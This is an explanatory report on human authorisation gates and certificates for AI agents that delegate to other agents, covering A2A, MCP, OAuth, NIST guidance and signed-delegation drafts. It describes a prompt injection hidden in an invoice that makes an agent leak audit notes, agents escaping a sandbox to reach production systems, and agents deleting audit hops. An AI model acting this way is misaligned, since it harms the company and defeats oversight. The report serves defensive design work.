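# Human authorisation gates for AI agents that call other agents at runtime

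## Agents that call other agents, and how software permission works today

A human authorisation gate is a check that keeps an AI agent out of a piece of automated work until a named person has signed a record admitting it. Most designs for such gates date from 2025 and 2026, and many are still preprints or drafts. They respond to a change in how companies assemble software. An agent that a manager has set up and authorised for one job may now look for other agents to help while the job is running, and those agents may look for more, so the manager may never have heard of the others.

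In this report, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools or other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and calls other agents to do parts of it, and a task handled this way is a composed workflow. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, trace much of the difficulty of controlling agents' access to one difference from older software. Programmers of a conventional distributed system specify in code which component calls which, whereas an agent decides its calls as it runs, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever else it has read. Its plan is therefore often incomplete when somebody grants it authority.

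In an invented company, the finance manager authorises an accounts assistant, A, to process supplier invoices and close the books each month. The head of internal audit authorises an audit assistant, B, to search the same books for errors and fraud. Both assistants call a tax-checking agent, C, which the company also runs, to check whether the company has handled tax correctly. For invoices in foreign currencies, C calls a currency agent, D, which belongs to another firm. Neither manager chose D. D is a particular concern for the head of audit, because the invoices that B sends for checking could show an outsider which transactions the auditors find suspicious.

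### How one agent finds and calls another

Two open protocols cover most of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, data sources and services, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY has its own identity service to promote, but it bases its account of what A2A leaves undefined on quotations from the specification.

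The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that accepts calls to make available an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, provider, skills and network address, and the kind of credentials it expects from callers. C could find D's card at a standard address on the currency firm's website, through a registry, or at an address somebody had configured beforehand. C then sends D a message. D either answers at once or opens a Task, a numbered record of the job's current state, such as "working", "completed" or "failed".

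The protocol is meant to let agents cooperate without seeing each other's plans, memory or tools. That lets firms connect products whose inner workings they would not share. It also means C cannot tell from the protocol whether D converts the currency itself or hands the invoice to a fifth agent.

### The vocabulary of permission

Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation sets what that caller may do. D can verify that a request comes from C without being able to determine whether C should be making it.

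A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keyholder produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since. A2A allows but does not require a provider to sign its Agent Card, and it recommends that callers check at least one signature before trusting a card. C could use a valid signature on D's card to confirm that the currency firm published the list of skills, but not that the list is accurate or that D performs those skills well.

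An access token is a string of characters that a program attaches to its requests in place of a password. A separate authorisation server issues it, and the service that receives it checks it before responding. The scope of a permission is the set of resources, operations, amounts and times it covers. In OAuth, the token standard most of these systems use, scopes are short labels such as "files:read". A token that only permits reading files does not by itself let its holder change them.

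Least privilege is the long-standing rule that an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. It is awkward to apply to agents because the agent picks its own plan, and two plans for the same goal may need different permissions. Current practice is also far behind the rule. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software that several programs may use at once. An organisation cannot use a shared key to tell which agent acted or to restrict just one of them.

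AGNTCY gives a more dramatic example to support narrow permissions. In a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents with a legitimate objective escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY attributes this to authority being granted to the agent as a whole rather than for its task. The example supports the general worry about broad authority better than it supports narrow permissions as the remedy, because a narrower token does not repair a software flaw, though it may limit what an agent can reach after escaping.

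### Consent for one application

OAuth lets a program use a person's account without learning the person's password. Suppose A needs to read invoices in the company's ledger, which is reached through an MCP server. Under the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. A sends a request with no token. The ledger refuses it and replies with the scopes required and directions for finding the right authorisation server.
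2. A identifies itself to that server and opens a browser page for the finance manager. The request names the ledger as the place where A will use the token.
3. The manager agrees that A may have the access it asks for.
4. The authorisation server returns a code through the browser, and A exchanges the code for an access token.
5. A attaches the token to every request. Each time, the ledger checks that the token is valid and that the server issued it for this ledger and no other service.

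If A later needs to change an invoice as well as read it, the ledger rejects the request again and lists the missing scope, and A then requests a token with the added scope. MCP's term for this is step-up authorisation.

The arrangement works well because the finance manager is present, knows what A is, and can connect the request on the screen to something she wants done. The program asking for access is also the one that will use it.

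### What happens when A calls C and C calls D

When A asks C to check the tax on an invoice, C also needs access to the ledger. Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it, so if A shared its token, C could do everything A can do there, and the ledger would record C's actions as A's. MCP forbids its servers to accept tokens meant for another service or to pass such tokens on. C therefore needs its own token, and somebody has to consent to it.

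The finance manager could do so, but she would face a request from an agent she did not choose, perhaps at two in the morning when the month-end run reaches its first odd invoice. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, acknowledges that OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions between a user and an application, while agents' tasks can run for a long time, cross several systems and need further privileges as new information turns up. It is easier for an administrator to give C standing access to everything that any of its callers might need.

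Standing access exposes an agent to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its rights for the wrong party. Suppose C can read the ledger for A's tasks and the auditors' working notes for B's. A supplier hides a line of text in an invoice asking for any audit comments on its account. A forwards the invoice to C, which treats the line as part of its instructions and includes the auditors' suspicions in the tax report it returns. A then passes them on in its reply to the supplier. Every token is valid and C is allowed to read the notes, but it read them while serving A's request instead of B's. A check on C's identity alone cannot detect that.

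The call from C to D crosses into another firm, which has its own authorisation server. AGNTCY describes the usual arrangement, in which somebody must register each calling agent with each partner in advance, then exchange and manage a secret for each pair. This makes it hard to choose partners while a task is running. A newer method lets a calling program use a web address as its identifier, and the partner's server can fetch the caller's details and public keys from that address. MCP already recommends this method where no earlier registration exists, although it is still an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) with no official standing.

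Easier registration establishes who C is. OAuth protects the service that receives a call, so a token from the currency firm limits what C may do at D. The finance manager and the head of audit need to know whether D should see their invoices and whether C should rely on D's answer, and neither registration nor the token settles this. Zhou and Zhang treat these as separate decisions. In their account, permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to somebody else's service, and a valid permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next.

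Otsuka and colleagues reach a similar verdict on the standard as a whole. In their assessment OAuth 2.0 handles a single step of delegation well and lacks a way to chain several, and its scopes do not correspond to what agents can do. Several Internet-Drafts from the summer of 2026 try to fill the gap:

- Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, would have an agent add up the scopes that a whole workflow requires and ask for them once. This spares the manager repeated questions. It also presupposes that A knows at the outset what C and D will need, which is exactly what an agent planning as it goes may not know.
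- IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) sets a ceiling for a group of agents and gives each member a scope no broader than that ceiling, an instance of attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it on.

### What A2A and MCP check on the way

Under A2A, D must authenticate every request that C sends. C should verify D's server through the certificates that secure websites, and may check the signature on D's card. D decides whether to grant C's request under the currency firm's own policy. The protocol does not require anyone on C's side to have approved D.

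Even D has little information on which to base its decision. AGNTCY points out that neither a Task nor a message in A2A has a field for the skill or operation that the caller wants. D infers it from free text. Unless the two firms agree on an extension, D therefore has no standard label to check against a rule such as "C may convert amounts but may not open an account".

A2A 1.0 lets an agent stop and ask for authorisation. If D lacks authority for a step, such as buying a historical exchange rate from a paid archive, it can move its Task to the "authorisation required" state and explain what it needs. C can then do the same with its own Task, and so can A, until the request reaches the finance manager. This is the closest either protocol comes to human permission inside a chain of agents, but it has two limits.

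One is that the agent that needs the authority has to start the pause itself. If D doesn't detect that a step needs permission, or its owner has instructed it not to ask, the manager receives no request. A gate, as the term is used for the designs in question, is outside the agent's control.

The other concerns the manager's answer. The current working draft of A2A expressly leaves undefined what the manager's decision covers, what form it takes, how long it lasts and how anyone withdraws it. The draft adds that reaching the "authorisation required" state does not in itself authorise anything, and that agents must not assume a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same Task. Those warnings are sensible, but they leave the undefined points to whoever builds the agents or issues the credentials. AGNTCY sketches a token that would tie the manager's decision to one Task and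 one named action, but states that its own service does not issue such tokens today.

MCP is stricter about tokens but covers fewer connections. Its authorisation rules are optional and apply only to connections over the web. A tool running on the same machine as the agent should instead take its credentials from its environment. Where the rules apply, the server checks that a token was meant for it, which prevents one common form of the confused deputy problem. This check would not have stopped the supplier's trick, because C used its own token where that token was valid.

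The flow in the July revision runs from a client to a server. In May, before that revision, *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, said firms were improvising the next step. It said the protocol settled how an agent gets a token for a server, but not how that server then calls other services on the user's behalf. The post mentions an open request to MCP's maintainers for explicit support of token exchange, in which a service trades the token it received for a new one suited to the onward call.

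### What NIST said in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought public input on agent identity through a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle authority that one party exercises on behalf of another, and how to tie an agent's identity to the human who authorises it. The draft lists OAuth and MCP, but not A2A, among the standards a demonstration project might use.

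The draft limits the first stage of work to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over them, and sets aside external agents from untrusted sources. A, B and C fall within that scope, but D may well fall outside it, depending on how far the company trusts the currency firm. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April that the draft was sound in direction but gave no guidance that anyone could implement. That criticism is fair, because the draft consists largely of questions.

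In August NIST published a post, based on the public comments, arguing that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. A detailed Japanese account of the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, lists the practices NIST warned against: lending an agent a person's login, so that nobody can later tell which of them acted; leaving long-lived keys in configuration files; and copying all of a person's rights to an agent. NIST also cautioned against relying on people to approve each action, since frequent requests teach them to click without reading. It suggested instead a "flight plan", a range of permitted actions that a person approves beforehand.

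Booth's (2026) post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* followed on 27 October with ten design principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should be treated as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be brought in as the stakes rise. What an agent is permitted to do should stay separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. NIST holds that a defence against the confused deputy problem needs delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions together. In the invented company, C would have to identify the request as coming from A's side and have no right to the audit notes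 while serving it. Any refusal would have to come from fixed rules, not a language model's judgement.

NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. Its project is still taking comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked implementations.

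## Why joining a workflow may need its own permission

A human authorisation gate adds to the controls that NIST recommends by having a person decide whether an agent may join a composed workflow at all.

1. Organisations usually review permissions one agent at a time.
2. Agents in combination can produce effects that no single review considered.
3. The person who authorised the first agent has not assessed the agents it picks later.
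4. An accountable person should decide before such effects occur.

Therefore an agent should need a human-signed permission to take part.

Premises 1 and 3 are fairly easy to accept. In the invented company, the finance manager consented to A and an administrator set C's standing access, but nobody there looked at D. An O'Reilly article on delegation gives an everyday example in which an assistant uses a document agent and an email agent to summarise a financial report and email the highlights to three people. In most current systems, nobody has explicitly authorised the email agent to read the report, and the logs record only that one service called another. The article promotes its author's own token design and its examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate premise 3 without showing how often the problem occurs.

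However, people often authorise things they have not assessed. A homeowner who hires a builder usually accepts the builder's choice of electrician. The finance manager could likewise accept C's choice of D, unless the combination can do something she would have wanted to know about. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2.

Premise 4 is a value judgement, and even if one accepts it, the conclusion does not quite follow. An accountable person could decide on each action, or approve a rule months in advance, instead of deciding on each agent that joins. The argument still lacks a reason to prefer making the decision when an agent joins.

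### Gatekeeping and composition

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) expresses premise 2 mathematically. It starts from two things that a permission-by-permission review can miss. Gatekeeping is the power to approve someone else's access to data that the agent cannot open. Composition means that an agent's reach depends both on its own permissions and on what the agents it can influence can do.

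The theory places a company's resources on a tree, with divisions near the top and individual files or keys at the ends of the branches. Two resources whose branches meet only at the top are 1/2 apart. The distance falls by a factor of four for each level further down that the branches meet. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then increases the distance for sensitive resources.

Two agents "meet" if one can write something that the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if they meet and their permissions span a large enough distance on the tree, using a threshold the company chooses. For a shared file, the distance is the greatest between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This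 is deliberately a worst case, because an agent may influence another along such a path without being able to command it.

Parisel next defines collusion, which requires no intent on any agent's part. A group meets the definition if it contains two agents, U and V, for which at least one of these holds:

- U can approve V's access to something, and U can influence V.
- U can approve V's access to something, and V can influence U, so the agent that wants access helps to shape the decision.
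- U can influence V, and the actions within their reach touch two areas that the company has ruled must stay separate.

In a worked example with ten agents, one agent writes evidence into a review queue. Another reads the queue and decides whether to release a resource the first agent is seeking. Each of the two has an effective reach of about 0.22, below the individual limit of 0.5, but together they fit the second pattern.

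The supplier's trick in the invented company supports premise 2 less strongly. It fits the third pattern if the company requires the ledger and the audit notes to be kept apart. But C can read both on its own, and a careful review of C could have caught that.

The main formal result is that collusion is monotone. If a group meets the definition at one threshold, that group and every larger group containing it also meet the definition at every lower threshold. This is because lowering the threshold can only add arrows, and enlarging the group keeps the original pair inside it.

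Safety does not carry over in the same way, because a group with no colluding pair can acquire one when an agent joins. The newcomer may belong to the pair, or it may link two agents that previously had no path between them. In the model, adding another agent, such as a supervisor, cannot undo this, so somebody has to remove an agent or change a permission or rule. This gives some reason for a check when an agent joins, which the four premises alone do not.

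Parisel reports no experiment. The theory also does not account for time, the order of actions or conditional approvals, and it assumes that the company has defined the tree and the separation rules correctly. It shows that separate reviews can miss a dangerous combination, but not how often this happens.

### An experiment on combined actions

There is some experimental evidence, though it concerns tools, not agents. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built a system with two checks. The first vets a tool before any agent may use it, and the second authorises each call in light of the current task. They tested the second check on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with a sequence of steps. They implemented the policy as formal logic rules, ordinary program code and instructions to a language model, and all three versions classified every scenario correctly.

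Without the rules about combinations, the program-code version still judged all 12 single calls correctly but only four of the eight sequences, and its overall accuracy fell from 100% to 80%. In all four errors, it allowed an unsafe sequence. With further rules removed, it got 10 of the 12 single calls and two of the eight sequences right. The language model's accuracy fell to 75% when it had the same facts but no explicit rules or list of risky combinations. In four of its five errors, it refused a safe request.

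In one case, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service for managing code. Both tools have passed vetting and the task permits each call, but the system's combination rules block the sequence because sensitive records could travel from the database to GitHub.

These percentages are poor estimates of what would happen outside the test. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, and software without a rule on combinations will miss cases that only such a rule catches. The GitHub case is more useful than the scores because it shows that a sequence of calls can be unsafe even when vetting and single-call checks both work as designed. It also complicates the case for human authorisation gates, since the admission stage let both tools in and a later automated check stopped them.

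### If software checks every effect, why ask who is taking part?

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system from the author's own company that checks each action just before it takes effect. The software rewrites the action in a standard form, so that requests to "deploy" or "release" the same payments service count as the same action. It then applies the company's policy to that action and to the current circumstances, such as how much the agents have spent so far. The software can permit, defer or deny the action, and nothing runs without a permit. In a chain of agents, every action needs its own authorisation. Fatmi considers it irrelevant whether an agent or an ordinary service proposed the action.

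If the check on actions works, a separate permission to join the workflow looks redundant. D can harm the company only through its actions, and the check blocks harmful ones whether D is an agent, a script or a clerk. The policy can also depend on earlier events, so it could block sending anything to an outside firm once C has read the audit notes. The company could not tell from a list of approved participants what any of them was about to do.

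But agents also influence one another without taking an action that anybody could block. Suppose D returns a wrong exchange rate, and C later uses it in a tax entry. The entry passes the check because C is allowed to post entries and the amount is plausible. Fatmi's standard form deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning, and Fatmi argues that a check at this point cannot establish whether the intention behind an action was correct.

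Whoever writes the policy also has to consider D, because the software can't permit C to send D an invoice until somebody has decided that D is an acceptable recipient. That decision is close to a participation permission. Fatmi's position is a good argument against relying on admission instead of checking actions, but a weaker one against using admission as one of the facts in those checks.

### Certified agents can still combine badly

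If one-at-a-time review is the problem, a signer who certifies D after looking only at D repeats it. In Parisel's worked example, the company has explicitly authorised every influence between agents, yet two pairs still meet the definition of collusion. Parisel therefore requires three things for least autonomy: a limit on each agent's reach, explicit authorisation of each influence, and no colluding pair.

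The argument holds only if somebody considers D together with the agents it would join. Even in a large company, software would need to test only ordered pairs of agents, because collusion in Parisel's sense can always be reduced to a pair. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs and fifty form 2,450, whereas the number of possible groups doubles with each additional agent. The software could run the test whenever an agent asks to join and show the signer any pair it flags. It would also have to retest the existing pairs, because D might connect them.

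Even then, the test would miss any combination that the company's rules don't cover. A participation permission can require someone to look at a combination before it runs, but a certificate is not evidence that the resulting workflow is safe.

### A written policy could decide without a person

ToolGuardian stopped the database sequence without asking anybody. Fixed rules give the same answer at any hour, while people's judgement of such requests is unreliable. Arguably, an accountable person also did decide, as premise 4 demands, when the company adopted the rules. Fatmi takes roughly this view. Under this approach, a person is consulted only when the policy defers an action, and their answer becomes another input when the software applies the policy again.

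Much of this is right. One signed rule covering all of the company's own agents may satisfy premise 4 just as well as a separate signature for each, when their software is familiar and their permissions are known.

Unfamiliar agents are harder to vet. Ravindran and Deochake also tested automated vetting, using 16 tools, eight of which were malicious versions of real tools with unchanged descriptions. With the most effective mix of evidence, the software rejected six of the malicious tools and let in the other two with restrictions or warnings. The logic-rule version also restricted all eight harmless tools, so its verdicts did little to distinguish them from the two malicious tools it had not rejected. After the researchers added source-code analysis, that version rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. One of those two was a terminal controller, which has legitimate powers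 that an attacker would also want.

The experiment had no human reviewers, so it does not show that a person would have done better. It does suggest that rules will leave some cases where somebody has to make a judgement and answer for it. Whether to admit D, an outside agent that nobody at the company has dealt with, is probably one of those cases. The original conclusion should therefore be weakened to say that an agent needs either its own signed permission or cover under a rule that a named person has signed.

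### What counts as taking part

A company can only apply this if it can tell when an agent has joined, which is less obvious than it sounds.

Suppose A has a thousand invoices to process and starts nine copies of itself to share the work. The rule proposed in the O'Reilly article would forbid exact copies, because it gives every sub-agent strictly fewer permissions than its parent. But asking the finance manager to sign nine more certificates for the same program seems pointless. The copies add no reach on Parisel's measure, because ten identical sets of permissions combine into the same set.

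Copying an agent can also weaken spending limits and approval rules. If A may pay out £5,000 a day, ten copies may pay out £50,000 unless they share one limit. And if one agent must request a payment and another must approve it, two copies could satisfy the rule even though the same planted instruction would probably mislead both. A participant therefore has to be defined by its configuration, meaning the program together with its model, standing instructions and permissions. Copies with the same configuration share one certificate and count as a single agent for spending limits and for any rule that requires two agents. A copy with an extra tool has a different configuration, so it counts as a new participant.

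An agent presented as a tool raises a different difficulty. The currency firm could offer D as an MCP tool for converting amounts instead of publishing an A2A card for it. C would send an amount and get a number back, but couldn't tell whether it came from a lookup table or from a language model with helpers of its own. If only programs labelled as agents count as participants, a provider can avoid the gate by changing the label. Ignoring the label, as Fatmi does, makes sense here, but a definition that covered every service would require a certificate even for a weather forecast service.

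A better test is whether the program can choose its own next steps or decide where to send the data. An outside caller usually cannot observe this, so the company would have to assume that the program can, unless the company runs the program itself and has examined it, or the provider has committed to fixed behaviour.

Two agents can also work together without either calling the other. Suppose A lists unusual invoices in a shared spreadsheet, and a forecasting agent that neither manager has thought about reads it every night. A gate that intercepts calls between agents would not be triggered. Parisel's theory covers this case because it counts two agents as meeting when one has permission to write a file and the other has permission to read it. Influence runs from the writer to the reader. All five meetings in the worked example take place through shared queues. Taking part in a workflow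 therefore has to mean being able to influence what another agent does, with or without a call.

That definition is so broad that, where most agents can read and write the same shared drive, nearly all of them count as taking part in every workflow. Parisel's threshold removes links from the graph, but it can remove ones that matter. In the worked example, the queue that carries the release decision back to the requesting agent falls below the threshold (0.014 against 0.219) because the resources at both ends belong to the same department. The analysis still flags that pair, but only because the company has separately recorded which agent can approve what. Since there is no call to block, the company would also have to enforce the permission at the spreadsheet, by refusing to let the forecasting agent read A's entries until somebody had admitted it to the workflow.

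## What a human-signed certificate contains and what it proves

Suppose the finance manager decides that C may check tax for A. A gate can apply her decision only if somebody records it in a form software can read, and the company can hold her to it only if the record shows what she agreed to. Companies already rely on several kinds of signed record about software, but most of them record something other than this kind of decision.

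### Four things people call certification

Authentication relies on proof of identity, such as the currency firm's website certificate or its signature on D's Agent Card.

A quality or safety rating records how well an agent did in somebody's tests. An accountancy body might report that C applied the right tax rate to 97 invoices out of 100. The finance manager would want to know that figure, but she would still have to decide whether C may see her ledger.

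The signer decides whether an agent may take part. She could reasonably keep out a highly rated agent that belongs to a competitor and admit a mediocre one for work that a clerk will check.

Approval covers a single action. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard. She confirms the request, and the system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request. She then mentions that the dashboard's owner is away and asks the assistant to grant the access itself. The application refuses because, although her sign-in and confirmation are still valid, neither lets the assistant change permissions.

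These records are easy to confuse because software checks them all in much the same way, by testing a signature. A gate that admitted any agent with a validly signed card would admit D because the currency firm vouched for it. If the company treated the manager's approval of one currency conversion as admission, D would keep access that she meant to give only once. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft about approvals of actions, likewise distinguishes these approvals from a user's delegation to an agent's operator and from the identity of the services involved.

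### A certificate for C

The certificate below is invented, but most of its fields have counterparts in drafts published in 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 417 |
| Signer | Finance manager, key FM-2 |
| Agent and version | C, tax checker; fingerprint of its program, model, standing instructions and permissions |
| Permitted callers | A |
| Scope | Read the ledger entry for the invoice that A sends; return a tax report to A |
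| Further delegation | C may send D the currency, date and amount; D may pass nothing on |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Revocation | Company's certificate register; check before each call |
| Text shown | Fingerprint of the page the manager read before signing |
| Signature | Value computed from all the entries above |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different value, so the gate can compare fingerprints instead of whole files. C's fingerprint covers its full configuration because a copy of C with an extra tool counts as a new participant.

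The certificate names only A as a caller. The head of audit would sign a separate certificate for calls from B, allowing access to the audit notes. One certificate could cover both callers, but only if it tied each caller to its own data. Dalugoda (2026) acknowledges in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* that his own design has a similar gap. It lists the authorised tools separately from the authorised resources, so a record with two databases, a reading tool and a writing tool cannot show which tool the person allowed on which database. If C's certificate listed A and B in one field and the ledger and audit notes in another, the supplier who hid a request for audit comments in an invoice would succeed again. Dalugoda plans to attach permitted actions to each resource in the next version.

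The entry on further delegation is more contentious. Dalugoda thinks it is a mistake to limit how far authority can be passed on, because nothing can stop an agent from lending its credential to another, and a limit only gives it a reason to hide having done so. He would rather hold each agent responsible for whatever results from the authority it passes on. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) instead has software reject any delegation chain above a maximum length. The limit is worth having for C, because the company runs C and can block its other calls. But the company cannot see inside the currency firm, so "D may pass nothing on" is only a promise that the company would have to enforce through a contract.

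The revocation entry should be inside the signed text. Otherwise an attacker could change only that entry and direct the gate to a register that never lists withdrawals. The entry for the text shown follows Vuppala's advice that a record should state what the person saw and approve only that. An auditor may later need to compare the page the manager read on screen with the data file the gate read.

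### Checking the certificate

When A sends C an invoice, the gate would check certificate 417 as follows.

1. It looks up the finance manager's public key in the company's own list of signers and confirms that she may sign for A's workflows.
2. It uses that key to test the signature against the exact text of the certificate. If somebody has added B to the permitted callers, the test fails.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the C that is about to run and compares it with the one in the certificate.
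4. It authenticates the caller and confirms that it is A.
5. It compares the request with the scope.
6. It compares today's date with the period of validity.
7. It asks the register whether anyone has withdrawn the certificate.

Any failure blocks the call. Since a signature covers exact characters, the signer's software and the gate must write the fields in the same order with the same spacing. Both Dalugoda and Nelson prescribe a standard layout for this reason.

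A company using Delegation Receipts, the records that Nelson proposes, would still have to keep its own list of signers and their public keys. Each receipt carries its signer's public key, and the signature check uses that key. But anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a receipt with it, and none of the 15 checks in the draft connects the key to a named person.

The supplier's hidden request for audit comments now fails, because the certificate does not cover the audit notes and the gate blocks C from reading them for A. If the hidden text instead causes C to apply a lower tax rate, every check passes. When C calls D, the gate checks D's own certificate in the same way and confirms that C is sending only the currency, date and amount.

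### Human Delegation Provenance

Certificate 417 records what C may do, but not what the finance manager asked for on a given day or how each agent interpreted her request. Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) records both in a token, a small signed file passed along with the task. HDP is an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing.

The token begins with a header, the person's identity and a scope, which includes the person's request in ordinary language. The issuer, meaning the system or person that creates the token, signs these three parts. This is the root signature. Each agent that handles the task then adds a "hop", giving its name, the time and a summary of what it took the task to be. If h₁ is the first hop, h₂ the next and so on, the signatures are:

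s₀ = Sign(header, person, scope)

sₙ = Sign(s₀, h₁, s₁, …, hₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, hₙ)

Each new signature covers everything before it. Suppose the manager asks A to process November's invoices, A asks C to check the tax on one of them, and C asks D to convert the amount. D's summary reads "convert the amount and look up the supplier's credit rating". An auditor who reads the hops in order can see that D added the credit lookup. If somebody rewrites C's hop to make C look responsible for the lookup, both C's and D's signatures fail verification.

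The auditor can check all this offline with only the issuer's public key, and will get the same result years later. The software confirms the format version, verifies the root signature, checks that the hops are in order and their times never go backwards, verifies each hop's signature, and compares the number of hops with any maximum the issuer set.

The check cannot reveal a hop missing from the end. If C deletes D's hop, the remaining signatures are still correct, because none of them covered D. Comparing the last hop with the agent that handed over the token doesn't help, because C is that agent. An agent can also pass on a task without adding a hop. Dalugoda therefore recommends that a component outside the agent's control, such as a gateway, record the hops.

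In the current version, the issuer signs every hop with the same key it used for the root. A hop that names C therefore shows that the issuer recorded C's part, not that C agreed to it or knew of it. Likewise, unless the finance manager is herself the issuer, the root signature shows only that some system recorded her request. Anyone with the key can check a token offline, but agents can add to it only while they can reach the issuer. This is awkward for D, because the company's issuer would have to sign for another firm's agent.

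HDP's purpose has also changed. In March, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) had agents verify the token before acting and check that it had not expired and belonged to the current session. The October draft forbids services from granting or refusing an action because of a token. It credits the change to a reviewer, Alan Karp, who objected that adding a second permission check alongside a system's own gives attackers another target, and that the main system may wrongly treat the second check's refusals as faults.

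That objection applies to participation certificates too, since a gate that reads them can refuse calls. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) raises a related worry that if agents are admitted through a separate credential, two components decide on access and can disagree. A company could largely avoid this problem by making the certificate one input to its existing access decision. For instance, the authorisation server could refuse to issue C a token for the ledger unless certificate 417 is valid. The HDP token could still travel alongside as a record.

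### Delegation Receipts

Nelson's draft also has no official standing, but it addresses the decision itself. It focuses mainly on the operator, meaning the developer or company that builds and deploys the agent. For example, an outside developer might maintain A. The finance manager agrees to one set of instructions, but the developer later changes them so that A pays small invoices without asking.

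Under the draft, the developer first shows the manager the instructions, the proposed scope and the period of validity. She then signs a receipt containing the allowed and denied actions, some prohibitions the developer may not override, and a fingerprint of the instructions. Her software submits the receipt to an append-only log, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The log returns a timestamp and a proof that it holds the receipt, and A may not start until that proof arrives.

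Before each action, software checks whether the signer has revoked the receipt, then checks the signature, dates, scope and prohibitions. It also computes a fingerprint of the current instructions, which won't match the one in the receipt if the developer has changed them. Further checks apply only when the receipt contains certain optional fields. The timestamp also helps settle disputes, because the developer cannot create a receipt after the action and claim that it came first.

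The log has a weakness similar to the one in HDP's chain. Nelson notes that linking the entries does not reveal whether someone has discarded the latest ones or shown different readers different versions of the log, and recommends independent monitoring. More seriously, the draft has the agent run the checks on itself, so the company would have to move them into separate software to use them as a gate.

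The draft also does not require a person to admit each agent. An orchestrator can issue a sub-receipt to an agent it calls if the sub-receipt permits strictly less than the original receipt, and only the original needs the user's signature. A could therefore bring in an unfamiliar agent under the manager's receipt without her signing again.

| | HDP token (October draft) | Delegation Receipt (June draft) |
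|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The issuer, for the person's request and for every hop | The user; an orchestrator for sub-receipts |
| When software uses it | During a later audit | Before every action |
| What a valid one proves | The issuer recorded this request and these hops, and nobody has altered them | The holder of a particular key agreed to this scope before the logged time |
| What it leaves to trust | That the person made the request, the summaries are true and no final hops are missing | Whose key it is, that the log is complete and, unless the receipt has an optional field, which model is running |

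The last entry in the table is an optional field that holds a fingerprint of the model's name, version, instructions and settings. Protected hardware can confirm that the running system still matches this fingerprint, in case the operator has replaced the model since the user signed.

Certificate 417 is closer to a Delegation Receipt than to an HDP token, because the manager signs it with her own key and a gate can act on it. Unlike a Delegation Receipt, the certificate names the agent it admits and the agents that may call that agent.

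### Showing that a person signed

A valid signature establishes that somebody or something used a key. If the finance manager's key is a file on a server, any program that can open the file, which may include agent A, can sign in her name. Vuppala argues that the record means nothing if an agent can click its own approve button.

A passkey makes this harder. It is a pair of keys whose secret half is controlled by her phone, computer or security key, or by an account that synchronises those devices. The device uses the secret key only after she unlocks it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. When she signs a certificate, the company's website sends the device a value computed from the certificate's text, and the device signs a message that includes that value. A separate hardware key protects her better because the secret key never leaves it, so a program that has taken over her computer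 cannot copy the secret key.

Vuppala would accept an ordinary signed-in session for routine requests. For riskier ones he wants something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check that a live person is present. Nelson accepts passkeys and recommends hardware protection but requires neither, so a valid Delegation Receipt alone is not evidence that a human was present.

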